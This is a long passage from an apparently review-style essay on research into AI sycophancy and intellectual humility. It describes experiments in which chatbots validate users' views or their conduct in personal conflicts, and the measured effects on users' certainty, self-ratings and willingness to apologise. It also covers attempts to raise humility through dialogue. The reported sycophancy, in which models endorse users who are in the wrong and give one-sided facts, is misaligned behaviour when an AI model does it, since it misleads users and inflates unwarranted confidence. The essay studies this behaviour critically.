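Real people seem to respond less to simple agreement than the simulated user does. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people each looked at 160 photographs and estimated how likely it was that the person shown was over 21. After each estimate, they saw an AI's verdict, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer.

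When people were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 and the AI agreed, their estimates changed by less than one percentage point on average. They had little room to become surer, but agreement also had no detectable average effect on people who were only 62% sure. When the AI disagreed, people who were nearly certain that someone was over 21 lowered their estimates from 98% to 78% on average.

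This AI was about as informative as the housing adviser. It said "over 21" for 83% of people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under. If its errors had been unrelated to the participants' own, its agreement should have raised someone's confidence from 62% to about 82%. The warranted rise is smaller because the AI and the participant were judging the same photograph, and a misleading one could fool both. But half the participants knew these accuracy rates, and they updated in much the same way as those who didn't. People therefore seem to give bare agreement too little weight, at least on this task.

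This counts against the idea that users become more certain each time an assistant agrees with them. However, assistants usually give reasons as well, and the simulated chatbot replied with new evidence rather than verdicts. Batista and Griffiths' participants did become more confident after seeing new examples that fitted their guesses. Telling users "you're right" may raise their confidence less than giving them more reasons to think so.

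The simulation also leaves out everything the user might learn elsewhere. She discusses a single question for 100 rounds without reading a leaflet, speaking to a doctor or losing interest. This may resemble the experience of someone who withdraws into long conversations with a chatbot, but most people do not use chatbots this way. An occasional independent source could move her back towards the truth, although she would give it little weight if she were already nearly certain.

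It is also unclear how sycophantic real assistants are in the model's sense. Chandra and colleagues use a rough figure of 50% to 70% of replies, based on earlier tests by Fanous and colleagues. According to Batista and Griffiths, those tests found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but the tested models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. The 58.2% figure therefore doesn't mean that more than half of an assistant's replies support the user regardless of the truth. This uncertainty affects how often Chandra and colleagues' model predicts a spiral, but not whether sycophancy raises the risk, since even a 10% rate was enough to raise it.

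### Do users learn to discount an unreliable assistant?

The danger would be limited if users soon learned how much weight to give an assistant's agreement. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested whether people learn from an assistant's track record. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for a wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The researchers recorded how often people switched to the AI's answer.

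In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant had been unsure about. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI argued for a wrong answer.

| Experiment | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Switched, if the AI had always been right | Switched, if the AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure of last answer | Yes | 95% | 61% |
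| 2: unsure of last answer | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: confident in last answer | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: confident in last answer | No | 38% | 48% |

People learned to discount the bad assistant only when they found out the correct answers. Without that feedback, its record made no significant difference, even though the instructions had warned everyone that the assistant might not always be correct. Even with feedback, most people who were unsure of their answer followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row.

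In the second experiment, participants without feedback rated the bad assistant as wrong more often than the good one, but they were just as likely to follow it. They were also harder to persuade of false answers than of true ones in the early conversations, when they felt sure of their own answers. They seem to have rejected particular claims without concluding that the assistant was unreliable.

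Users also seem to trust AI a good deal from the start. In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% of people switched to the AI's answer and 50% to the human's. After that, a good record added little to the AI's influence, while a mixed record reduced it.

People can be slow to learn how accurate an AI is, even with feedback. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and found out after every answer whether it was right. Their beliefs about its accuracy moved in the right direction, but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes.

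Suppose a user thinks an assistant is right 80% of the time and gives that belief as much weight as ten past answers. If she sees it give five wrong answers in a row, her estimate should fall to 8 ÷ 15, or 53%. If she updated at half that rate, it would fall only to about 67%. Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People who ended one task rating the AI's accuracy 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although its accuracy differed between tasks. An assistant that is good at grammar may therefore get some undeserved trust when it gives advice about a quarrel.

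The average combines two kinds of response. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that people didn't change their estimate after feedback 67% of the time. When they did change it, they moved almost as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Where estimates stayed the same, some people may have ignored the feedback, while others may have changed their minds too slightly to bother moving the slider.

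None of these experiments tested whether people learn to discount agreement. Jones and colleagues' assistant agreed with participants in half of the early conversations, whether or not it was reliable, and always disagreed in the decisive one. Learning that an assistant is sycophantic is probably harder than learning that it is inaccurate, because a user has to find out that it agreed with her when she was wrong. The tenant may find out if she takes her landlord to court and loses, but someone who asks whether they treated a friend fairly may never find out.

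Users' ratings provide little evidence that people discount an assistant's agreement without being prompted to. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of an assistant. People trusted the two sycophantic versions about as much as the default one. They trusted the fourth version, which was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, less than the default, with an average rating of 3.7 out of 5 compared with 4.3. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, so people may have been reacting to its bluntness.

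Researchers could test more directly whether users discount the assistant's agreement by asking them how likely it would have been to agree if they had been wrong. A user who answers "30%" thinks the assistant is an independent adviser, and her extra confidence follows from that belief. A user who answers "90%" but has still become much more confident knows that the agreement is weak evidence and has failed to allow for it, which is closer to a lapse in humility.

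## Can conversation make people more humble?

Some research on relationships suggests that people exaggerate what they know partly to protect their self-esteem. Someone who feels accepted has less to protect and can admit a mistake more easily, so a warm and attentive assistant might leave its users humbler than a cold one would. An assistant that agrees with its users, however, may make them surer of themselves.

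Some failed attempts to raise humility fit this idea. According to the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, researchers first tried telling people about their intellectual limitations, which seemed to make them defensive. Later work by Koetke and colleagues (2023) suggests that showing people their mistakes can make them humbler if they also get a chance to affirm that being wrong is all right.

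### Feeling understood

"Perceived responsiveness" is psychologists' term for the sense that other people understand, validate and care about us. Reis and colleagues (2018) tested its effect on humility in three experiments and a diary study. Reis describes all four in *The Interpersonal Side Of Intellectual Humility*, published in Science Trends.

The researchers used two methods to change how responsive people's partners seemed. In one, participants wrote about a time when someone close to them had been responsive or unresponsive. In the other, they listed either two or ten kind things their partner had done in the past week. Most people can think of two, but hardly anyone can think of ten, and those who struggle may start to wonder how much their partner appreciates them.

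Each experiment then measured a different kind of self-inflation:

- Students compared themselves with the average student on 23 traits, such as "athletic" and "imaginative".
- Adults rated how far they were personally responsible for 26 household tasks.
- Participants saw the answers to 13 trivia questions, such as how many singles the Beatles released, and said what they would have answered without seeing them. The closer they came to the truth, the more hindsight bias they showed.

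In all three experiments, people had a less inflated view of themselves when their partner seemed responsive. However, none of the measures tested whether people recognized that their beliefs might be wrong. Hindsight bias comes closest, because people who think they knew something all along overlook evidence of their own ignorance.

The experiments also compared feeling appreciated with feeling unappreciated, so the results could mean that appreciation made people humbler or that a lack of it made them boastful. In the second case, a warm assistant would do little to make users humbler if they already feel appreciated.

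In the diary study, students reported on their day for two weeks. On days when they felt better understood, they showed less hindsight bias and described themselves as more open to opposing views. A good mood could explain both results. Itzchakov, Reis and Rios (2024), in *Perceiving others as responsive lessens prejudice*, addressed this in five studies with 3,362 participants. After they adjusted for mood and social desirability, responsiveness still predicted humility a few days later. In another study, they added a group who recalled a pleasant interaction, to check whether good feelings alone explained the effect.

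Responsiveness also made people more ambivalent. Visser and Mirabile found less ambivalence among people whose social networks shared their views. Feeling understood and hearing agreement may therefore have opposite effects, even though the same friend often provides both. It is unclear how far this applies to AI, because the participants were thinking about people close to them.

### Self-affirmation before a debate

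People can also become less defensive by reflecting on a value that is important to them, which psychologists call self-affirmation. *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate* tested this with 303 people, mostly students. Some wrote about their most important value, while others wrote about why they liked or disliked drinks such as tea and milk. They then read eight arguments for keeping English tuition fees at £9,250 a year and spent 15 minutes debating which were strongest and weakest. In each debate group, an actor posing as a participant resisted whatever the others were about to agree on.

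Linguists who did not know which task each group had done coded recordings of the debates. They scored each speaker with a formula:

humility = qualified engagement − emphatic claims − servility

Qualified engagement counts responses such as "okay, but", and emphatic claims count words such as "obviously". Servility is the number of bare affirmations, such as "yeah", divided by one plus the other two counts. A speaker who says "yeah" five times and nothing else scores −5. If she also gives four qualified responses to the others' points, she scores 4 − 5/5, or 3. Unlike some questionnaires, this measure does not give people higher scores for agreeing with everything.

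The average score was −1.6 after self-affirmation and −3.8 after writing about drinks, a small effect (d = 0.27). About 61% of the people who had affirmed a value scored above the control group's average. The evidence is not strong, since the p-value was 0.048 or 0.039, depending on how the researchers accounted for people debating in groups. Some of the improvement could also have come from people speaking less, because under the formula a person who stayed silent would score 0, which is better than either average.

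Participants had filled in the Comprehensive scale before the writing task, so the experiment cannot show whether self-affirmation changes questionnaire scores. Those scores were almost unrelated to how humbly people debated, with correlations between the four subscales and the coded behaviour ranging from −0.07 to 0.05. A general questionnaire may predict behaviour better across many situations than in a single debate with strangers. Still, researchers shouldn't assume that a change in one measure will appear in the other.

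It is also unclear whether people debated more humbly because they felt secure. After writing about their values, they reported feeling more empathetic and humbler, but also sadder, more vulnerable and more scared. None of these feelings predicted how humbly they debated. Self-affirmation did not make them better at telling the strong arguments from the weak ones.

An assistant's praise is not necessarily a form of self-affirmation. A student who affirms herself by writing about why honesty matters to her gains no reason to think she is right about tuition fees. If an assistant praises how carefully she has thought about fees, that is closer to the false feedback in Barden and Petty's experiment, which made people more certain.

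### Guided conversations, courses and diaries

Thorson and colleagues (2025) found that humility increased more during guided conversations between people when participants felt an affiliation with their conversation partner. This fits the prediction about feeling understood, but becoming more open during a conversation may also lead someone to like the other person more. Mahjabin and Baten describe such gains as depending on this affiliation and on a good deal of guidance.

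Welker, one of Thorson's co-authors, has also tested an online course called Perspectives, which teaches people to talk across political differences. It consists mainly of 30-minute lessons on subjects such as moral psychology and active listening, with optional conversations between learners. *The Online Educational Program 'Perspectives' Improves Affective Polarization* (Welker, Duong and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials that used the General scale. Scores rose by 0.37 standard deviations among government finance officers and by 0.17 among college students, but did not rise significantly in the groups waiting to take the course. The officers' gain was still there eight weeks later.

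But many participants dropped out. After the course, the researchers had data from 62% of the officers assigned to take it but only 26% of those assigned to wait. If people who disliked the course were less likely to complete the second survey, the gain would look larger than it was. Several of the researchers work for the organisation that makes Perspectives.

The increase may also be limited to one kind of measure. In a much larger, non-randomized dataset of ordinary users of the course, agreement with statements about possibly being wrong rose by 0.26 standard deviations, but answers about feeling attacked when others disagree hardly changed (0.01). If people become humbler because they feel less threatened, both measures should have improved.

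The most direct test of respectful conversation found no benefit. *Does Collaborative Dialogue Increase Intellectual Humility About Ethics and Politics?* reports three main studies with 1,740 adolescents. Two compared students in an extracurricular dialogue programme with their peers, and the third randomly assigned students to almost an hour of supportive but rigorous dialogue. The researchers used self-reports, behavioural measures and analysis of what students wrote or said, and the results consistently contradicted the prediction that dialogue would make students humbler. Respectful conversation alone is evidently not enough, though dialogue might still increase humility on other topics or under particular conditions.

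Teaching has also had mixed results. Mahjabin and Baten cite a five-week philosophy course that introduced students to intellectual humility but did not reliably increase it, and a week-long philosophy camp that produced no measurable gain.

Keeping a diary has had better results. In *Training for Wisdom*, Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) asked 149 people to write about a social event each day for four weeks. Half wrote in the first person. The others used their own names and third-person pronouns, as in "Chris thinks", to help them see the event from a distance. A week before and a week after the diary period, participants came to a laboratory and wrote about a recent conflict or irritating encounter.

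Raters who did not know which kind of diary each person had kept scored these accounts for wise reasoning. People who had written in the third person improved significantly, even though none of them used it for themselves in the laboratory. They seem to have learned a way of thinking that they could use without the technique. A one-week experiment found the same effect, and the two experiments together had 555 participants.

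Intellectual humility was one of five themes in the wise reasoning score. The others included recognising other people's perspectives and looking for a compromise, so a person could score higher without becoming more willing to doubt their own beliefs. But as with the self-affirmation experiment, the evidence comes from what people did rather than how they rated themselves.

### A twelve-minute dialogue with an AI

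Mahjabin and Baten suspected that earlier attempts had failed to change general humility because they did not give people enough structured practice in examining their own thinking. They recruited 400 American adults online and randomly assigned half of them to a text conversation about intellectual humility with GPT-4.1. It had three stages of four minutes each:

1. Participants learned what intellectual humility is and explained it in their own words.
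2. They applied it to scenarios and analysed their own responses, for instance by considering the difference between facts and opinions.
3. They came up with situations in which humility helps or its absence causes problems, and explained why.

The stages follow Bloom's taxonomy, an educational framework that goes from remembering an idea to creating something with it. In each reply, the AI briefly addressed what the participant had written and asked one open question that built on it. The researchers call this Socratic, after Socrates, who questioned people about their assumptions.

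The control group talked to the same model for the same length of time, but about health care, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better. Everyone completed the General scale, rating its six statements from 1 to 7, before the conversation, immediately after it, and 14 days later.

| Conversation | Average at the start | Change straight afterwards | Change after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About humility | 5.88 | +0.26 | +0.14 |
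| Unrelated | 5.90 | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| Difference | | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The dialogue raised scores by 0.19 points more than the unrelated conversation did (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.27). That is about 1.1 points in total over six statements, equivalent to the average participant moving one answer up by about one step.

Mahjabin and Baten report a standardised effect of 0.46, which they call moderate. They divide the average gain by the standard deviation of people's changes. Dividing it by the standard deviation of people's starting scores (0.76) gives about 0.25, which better shows how far the dialogue moved the average participant relative to other people.

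The difference between the groups was the same after two weeks, among the 346 people who completed all three questionnaires and the others who provided some data, so the researchers found no sign that the effect had faded. But the dialogue group's gain had shrunk by almost half, from 0.26 to 0.14. The difference stayed the same because the control group's average fell by about the same amount. Some shared experience, such as having just had a pleasant chat or answering the same questions again, may have briefly raised scores in both groups.

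Changes in humility varied more among people who had the dialogue than in the control group. In the dialogue group, 14.5% improved by more than measurement error would readily explain, compared with 4.5% of controls. The effect did not differ detectably by political party or personality, although an experiment of this size could easily miss modest differences.

### Did people become humbler or learn the answers?

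The AI's instructions listed three parts of intellectual humility to teach: awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, openness to opposing views, and willingness to revise beliefs given strong evidence. The six statements on the General scale cover almost exactly these ideas. A participant spent 12 minutes explaining why it is good to change one's mind in response to evidence, then rated statements such as "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence."

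She might agree more strongly because she had begun to question her opinions. She might also have recognised the wording and known which answer the researchers hoped for, or wanted to sound consistent after just arguing that humility is valuable. The control group had no such lesson, so comparing the groups cannot rule out the last two explanations.

Mahjabin and Baten defend the use of self-report. They argue that no established behavioural test isolates general humility, and that the questionnaire is reliable and not unduly affected by people's wish to look good. They also point out that scores correlate with relevant behaviour, such as seeking information and evaluating arguments. They limit their claim to humility as validated questionnaires measure it, and call for behavioural measures to complement the scale.

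This reply answers a general objection to questionnaires better than the objection to this experiment. Leary and colleagues found almost no correlation between humility scores and social desirability, but nobody had just taught their participants what a humble person would say. A scale can work well in an ordinary survey even if a lesson on its contents would easily change people's scores.

The result after two weeks is better evidence for a real change, since a passing wish to please would probably have faded by then. But people can remember a lesson for two weeks, particularly when the same researchers ask them the same six questions. The lesson may also lead to real change, since someone who has learned to see changing her mind as a strength may find it easier to do.

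Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a third group that learns the same three ideas from a short text, without being asked about their own thinking. Two weeks later, everyone could do a calibration task and describe a recent disagreement. If both taught groups scored higher on the questionnaire but neither behaved differently from the controls, the lesson would mainly have changed how people describe themselves. If the dialogue group was also better calibrated, that would be evidence that the questioning had changed how people think.

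### Warmth and agreement

Even if part of the gain is learned wording, the experiment shows that a single conversation with an AI can change people's scores on a general humility questionnaire. Research on erosion needs a scale whose scores can change. GPT-4.1 conducted both kinds of conversation, so the difference came from its instructions rather than from the use of AI itself.

Other instructions could plausibly lower scores, for example by having an assistant spend 12 minutes asking a user why her critics are mistaken and praising her answers. Mahjabin and Baten did not test anything like this, so their results show only that an assistant can raise scores.

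They also instructed the AI to be friendly and accepting, based on the prediction that people are humbler when they feel understood and supported. But no group had the same dialogue with a cold or neutral AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the friendliness helped.

Ordinary assistants often combine warmth with agreement. A user who complains that her sister forgot her birthday might be told, "That sounds hurtful, and you're right that she was being selfish." The sympathy could make her feel understood and so less defensive, but the agreement could make her surer of her judgement without any new evidence. An assistant could instead reply, "That sounds hurtful. What do you think she would say about it?"

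The two effects are hard to separate because perceived responsiveness includes feeling validated, and agreement will make many users feel validated. Researchers could test four versions of an assistant, combining a warm or neutral tone with agreeing or not simply agreeing with the user. If feeling understood makes people humbler, the warm assistant that does not simply agree should produce the highest humility scores. The warm assistant that agrees could raise or lower scores, depending on which effect is stronger.

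## What does one conversation with an agreeable assistant do to certainty?

A few minutes with a chatbot instructed to agree makes people slightly surer of their political views. The effect of an ordinary assistant is less clear. In one experiment with 1,500 people, it made them more confident in their decisions but also moved those decisions away from their first inclinations, which most of the experts surveyed had not expected. The studies used different topics and measured different things, but much of the difference in their results comes from what they compared the assistant with.

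### How often do assistants side with their users?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

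The researchers then took the replies that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user had done or planned to do, and calculated the share that endorsed it for each model.

| Prompts | Endorsed by models, on average | Endorsed by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| Harmful actions | 47% | – |

Cheng and colleagues say models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, a figure that covers both the advice questions and the Reddit posts (Stanford, 2026). The 49% must be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase over zero can't be calculated. The Decoder likewise reports that individual models were 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. On the advice questions, models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as humans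 did.

The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero only because of how the researchers chose them. The percentages also leave out replies that took no clear side, so the median model's 87% is based on its replies to 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, less than a third.

Newer models are still agreeable. Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini accepted the user's framing of a situation in 50% of replies by default, and in 20% when told to put accuracy before agreement. After a simulated user repeatedly defended a wrong answer to factual questions, the default model was right 60% of the time and the accuracy-first version 82%. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time in how one-sidedly the models argued for what the user already favoured.

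### Chatbots instructed to agree

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated how far they supported gun control and how certain they were of their view. They then had a short conversation with one of four versions of GPT-4o and answered the same questions again:

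- an agreeable version, told to validate the participant's views
- a disagreeable version, told to question them and suggest other perspectives
- a default version with no special instructions
- a control version that talked about owning cats and dogs

The second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, extended this to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot increased certainty by 4.04 percentage points and extremity by 2.68. These are small changes. Someone at 70 on a 100-point certainty scale would move to about 74.

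Iyer reports that the disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the conversation about pets, but does not say what the two increases were measured against. Rathje and colleagues report in their abstract that the disagreeable chatbots reduced both extremity and certainty, while Conlon and Schwardmann say only that the agreeable and disagreeable versions sometimes shifted attitudes.

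Talking about pets controls for chatting with an AI but not for spending several minutes on gun control, so some of the increase in certainty could come from discussing the issue at all. Users of the default chatbot also discussed gun control, and it did not significantly increase extremity, which suggests that discussion alone did not make views much more extreme. Iyer does not report the default chatbot's effect on certainty.

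The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested why agreement has an effect. Some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed with the participant. People who talked to an agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

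This fits Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, in which examples chosen to match people's guesses made them more confident, and the age-guessing experiment, in which an AI's agreement alone had almost no effect. An assistant could therefore make someone surer of their views without flattery, by giving only the true facts that support those views. However, the third experiment mainly compared agreeable chatbots with disagreeable ones, so it does not show how much of the difference came from supportive facts and how much from opposing ones.

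Participants who talked to agreeable chatbots also became more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. In Reis's experiments, by contrast, people had a less inflated view of themselves when their partner seemed responsive, so validation from a chatbot does not seem to work like feeling understood by someone close. Participants also regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they had little reason to discount the agreement they received.

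### Being in the right after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, as the person other users had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the last experiment, people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an assistant that either took their side or disapproved.

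Everyone then rated how right they thought they were, from 1 to 7, and how willing they were to repair the relationship, such as by apologising or changing their behaviour.

| Experiment (participants) | What also varied | Difference in feeling in the right | Difference in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict (804) | Warm or machine-like style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict (801) | Reply labelled as from an AI or a human | +1.53 | −1.03 |
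| Own conflict, live chat (800) | – | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These effects are much larger than the ones on political views. Judging from the reported percentages, people in the live chat averaged about 4.2 with the disapproving assistant and 5.2 with the agreeable one. In the first experiment, the averages were on opposite sides of the midpoint, at about 3.3 for people who read the disapproving reply and 5.3 for those who read the agreeable one.

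Agreement affected what people wrote as well as how they rated themselves. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of people who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received endorsement. This may be partly because the agreeable replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view.

A warm tone made no significant difference to either rating. Telling people that the reply came from a human didn't either, although they trusted a supposed human more. This suggests that agreement, rather than friendliness, makes people surer that they behaved well, a question that research on feeling understood had left open. But a friendly tone in a single written reply is a weak test of whether warmth matters, because people may need a longer exchange before they feel that an assistant understands them.

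The experiments do not show how much of the difference came from agreement. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, so the disapproving assistant may have lowered people's ratings by as much as the agreeable one raised them. They had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that if a user says what she thinks and asks what to do next, an assistant that simply offers suggestions seems to accept her account of the situation.

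In the imagined conflicts, there was some reason to think the criticised person was wrong, because many Reddit users had said so. Nobody knows who was at fault in the conflicts people brought to the live chat. Some participants may have behaved well, and for them the disapproving assistant would be the one that misled them.

### Assistants without special instructions

Rathje and colleagues' default chatbot had little effect on how extreme people's political views were. Conlon and Schwardmann tested ordinary assistants on a much wider range of questions. Their 30 tasks included deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger, dividing savings between a safe account and an investment fund, and estimating someone's tax bill. About 1,500 participants each faced ten tasks. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to have no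 conversation, a conversation with a default assistant designed to resemble ChatGPT, or a conversation with a more sycophantic one. The conversations lasted about three minutes.

The default assistant was sycophantic too. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it tended to agree with and flatter people in all 30 tasks. The researchers told the more sycophantic assistant to help people feel confident in their leaning, which increased the supportive share to 77%.

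To measure the effect on decisions, they compared people who had leaned towards a higher number with people who had leaned towards a lower one. Without a conversation, the two groups' choices ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The default assistant changed that gap as follows:

change in gap = change among those leaning high − change among those leaning low
= −0.113 − 0.103
= −0.216

Each group moved about a tenth of a standard deviation towards the other, and the gap shrank to about 0.81 standard deviations. If a standard deviation were $1 in the task about giving to a stranger, people who had leaned towards a generous gift would give about 11 cents less on average, and those who had leaned towards giving little would give about 10 cents more.

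This happened in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was significant in only ten, even by a lenient standard (p < 0.10). Some of the overall narrowing comes from tasks with only two options, where people cannot move further in the direction they already favour. When the researchers replaced those choices with ratings of how likely each option was to be the best, the gap shrank by 0.134 standard deviations instead of 0.216.

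The more sycophantic assistant did not significantly change the gap. Sycophancy therefore did push people towards their first inclination, but something else in the default assistant outweighed it, which Conlon and Schwardmann think was useful information. A person who leans towards a generous gift has probably already thought of the reasons for generosity, so even one point on the other side may be new to her. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the default assistant. The gap did not narrow more in tasks where people deliberated longer, which counts against the idea that the assistant merely gave them more time to think.

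Before seeing the results, 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields read a description of the experiment and predicted the outcome. Most (85%) correctly expected the default assistant to be sycophantic, but 82% expected it to push people further apart. Only 10% predicted that it would narrow the gap between people's choices by at least as much as it did. Most of those who predicted any narrowing thought that sycophancy would backfire, for example because people would notice it and reconsider. Six of the 249 expected both that the assistant would bring choices closer together and that more sycophancy would work against this.

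People who used the default assistant moved towards the other side, yet became more confident that they had made the best decision. Their confidence rose by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and by 0.12 in tasks that depended on their own preferences. The more sycophantic assistant raised confidence more than the default one did and reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not significant in every analysis. Of the experiment's results, this looks most like the feared loss of humility, since confidence rose more where people had learned less.

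Naveed and Fain also measured confidence, but in opinions. Their 200 participants talked with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini about stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. The rise did not differ significantly between the default, accuracy-first, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic versions (p = 0.298).

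There was a clearer difference in how often confidence fell:

| Version of the assistant | Discussions after which confidence fell | Discussions after which the opinion became stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 13.9% | 19.0% |
| Default | 3.6% | 28.3% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 7.0% | 28.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9.7% | 26.4% |

After adjusting for other factors, the odds of a fall in confidence were about five times as high with the accuracy-first assistant as with the default one. But the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6). If the four groups were about the same size, it is based on confidence falling in roughly 20 discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and 5 with the default. The overall test of whether the four versions differed in how often confidence fell also narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of outcomes tested (p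 = 0.056).

People lost confidence more often after talking to the strongly sycophantic version than to the default. This could be chance, or some people may have become suspicious of an assistant that agreed with everything. Either way, the results do not support the idea that confidence becomes consistently less likely to fall as sycophancy increases.

The results also don't show that talking to an AI increased confidence, since everyone in the experiment talked to one. People might have become just as confident after writing about plastics for five minutes, or after answering the question a second time. The experiment had only about 50 people per version, compared with about 270 per group in Rathje and colleagues' first experiment, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of sycophancy on average confidence.

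### Why the results differ

A difference between two groups includes everything that differs between them, so each of these comparisons answers its own question.

| Comparison | Used by | What the difference includes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable and disapproving assistants | Cheng and colleagues | The effect of agreement and the effect of disapproval |
| Agreeable assistant and an unrelated chat | Rathje and colleagues | The effect of agreement and the effect of discussing the topic |
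| Default assistant and no chat | Conlon and Schwardmann | Everything about the conversation, including useful information |
| More sycophantic and default assistants | Conlon and Schwardmann; Naveed and Fain | Only the sycophancy added to the usual amount |
| Default and accuracy-first assistants | Naveed and Fain | The usual amount of sycophancy, and any difference in tone |

Rathje and colleagues' results show how much the choice of comparison can matter. If both of Iyer's figures for extremity are differences from the conversation about pets, the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots ended up almost 5 points apart (2.68 + 2.28). An experiment with only those two chatbots would have shown an effect nearly twice that of agreement alone. Cheng and colleagues' results may be inflated in the same way.

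Comparing two assistants without a group that had no conversation can make a harmless assistant look harmful. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the default assistant brought the two sides closer together, while the more sycophantic one left them about as far apart as they would have been without any AI. The gap between the sides was 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic assistant than with the default one. Without the no-conversation group, the researchers might have concluded that the sycophantic assistant drove people apart.

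Findings also differ on whether people like sycophancy, probably for the same reason. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the agreeable assistant more than the disapproving one and were more willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the default. People may like some agreement but not want more than ordinary assistants already provide.

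The right comparison therefore depends on the research question. Researchers need a group that doesn't use an assistant to find out whether people would be better off without one. To find out whether developers should make assistants less agreeable, they need to compare the default with a less agreeable version. The four groups in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment on repeated exposure allow several of these comparisons at once. Because people may read neutral replies as approval, researchers who use a neutral assistant should ask participants whether it seemed to take their side.

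The topic probably matters as well. People discussing abortion or a family quarrel have usually held their opinion for some time, and often want to be right. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had first seen most of their decisions only a minute earlier and had no reason to defend their first inclination. They also had more to learn from an assistant, which can explain how to work out a tax bill but has heard only one side of a quarrel. Still, the narrowing was about as large in tasks with a moral element as in the others, so moral questions alone do not seem to make an ordinary assistant push people towards their first inclination.

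Stronger instructions to agree do not always produce larger effects. Cheng and colleagues told their agreeable assistant to take the view that the user was not in the wrong, and the assistant had a large effect. Naveed and Fain told their strongly sycophantic version to put agreement ahead of accuracy, but it did not increase average confidence significantly more than the default version did. The supporting arguments an assistant gives may matter more than how firmly it agrees. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supportive arguments predicted the effect on choices better than agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor of the three.

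### Certainty, confidence and humility

These experiments also measured different things. Rathje and colleagues asked how certain people were of a political view. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether their behaviour had been right or wrong, not how sure they were of that judgement. Someone can rate her behaviour 6 out of 7 and still think her sister might have a point. The higher ratings show that people judged themselves more favourably, but they are only indirect evidence that people were surer.

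Conlon and Schwardmann measured confidence in two ways and got different results. After deciding how much of the $3 to give, participants said how certain they were that the best amount was within ten cents of their choice. Average confidence rose on questions of this kind. Participants also said how certain they were that the best amount was above $1.50 rather than below it. On questions of this second kind, the default assistant did not significantly change the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions.

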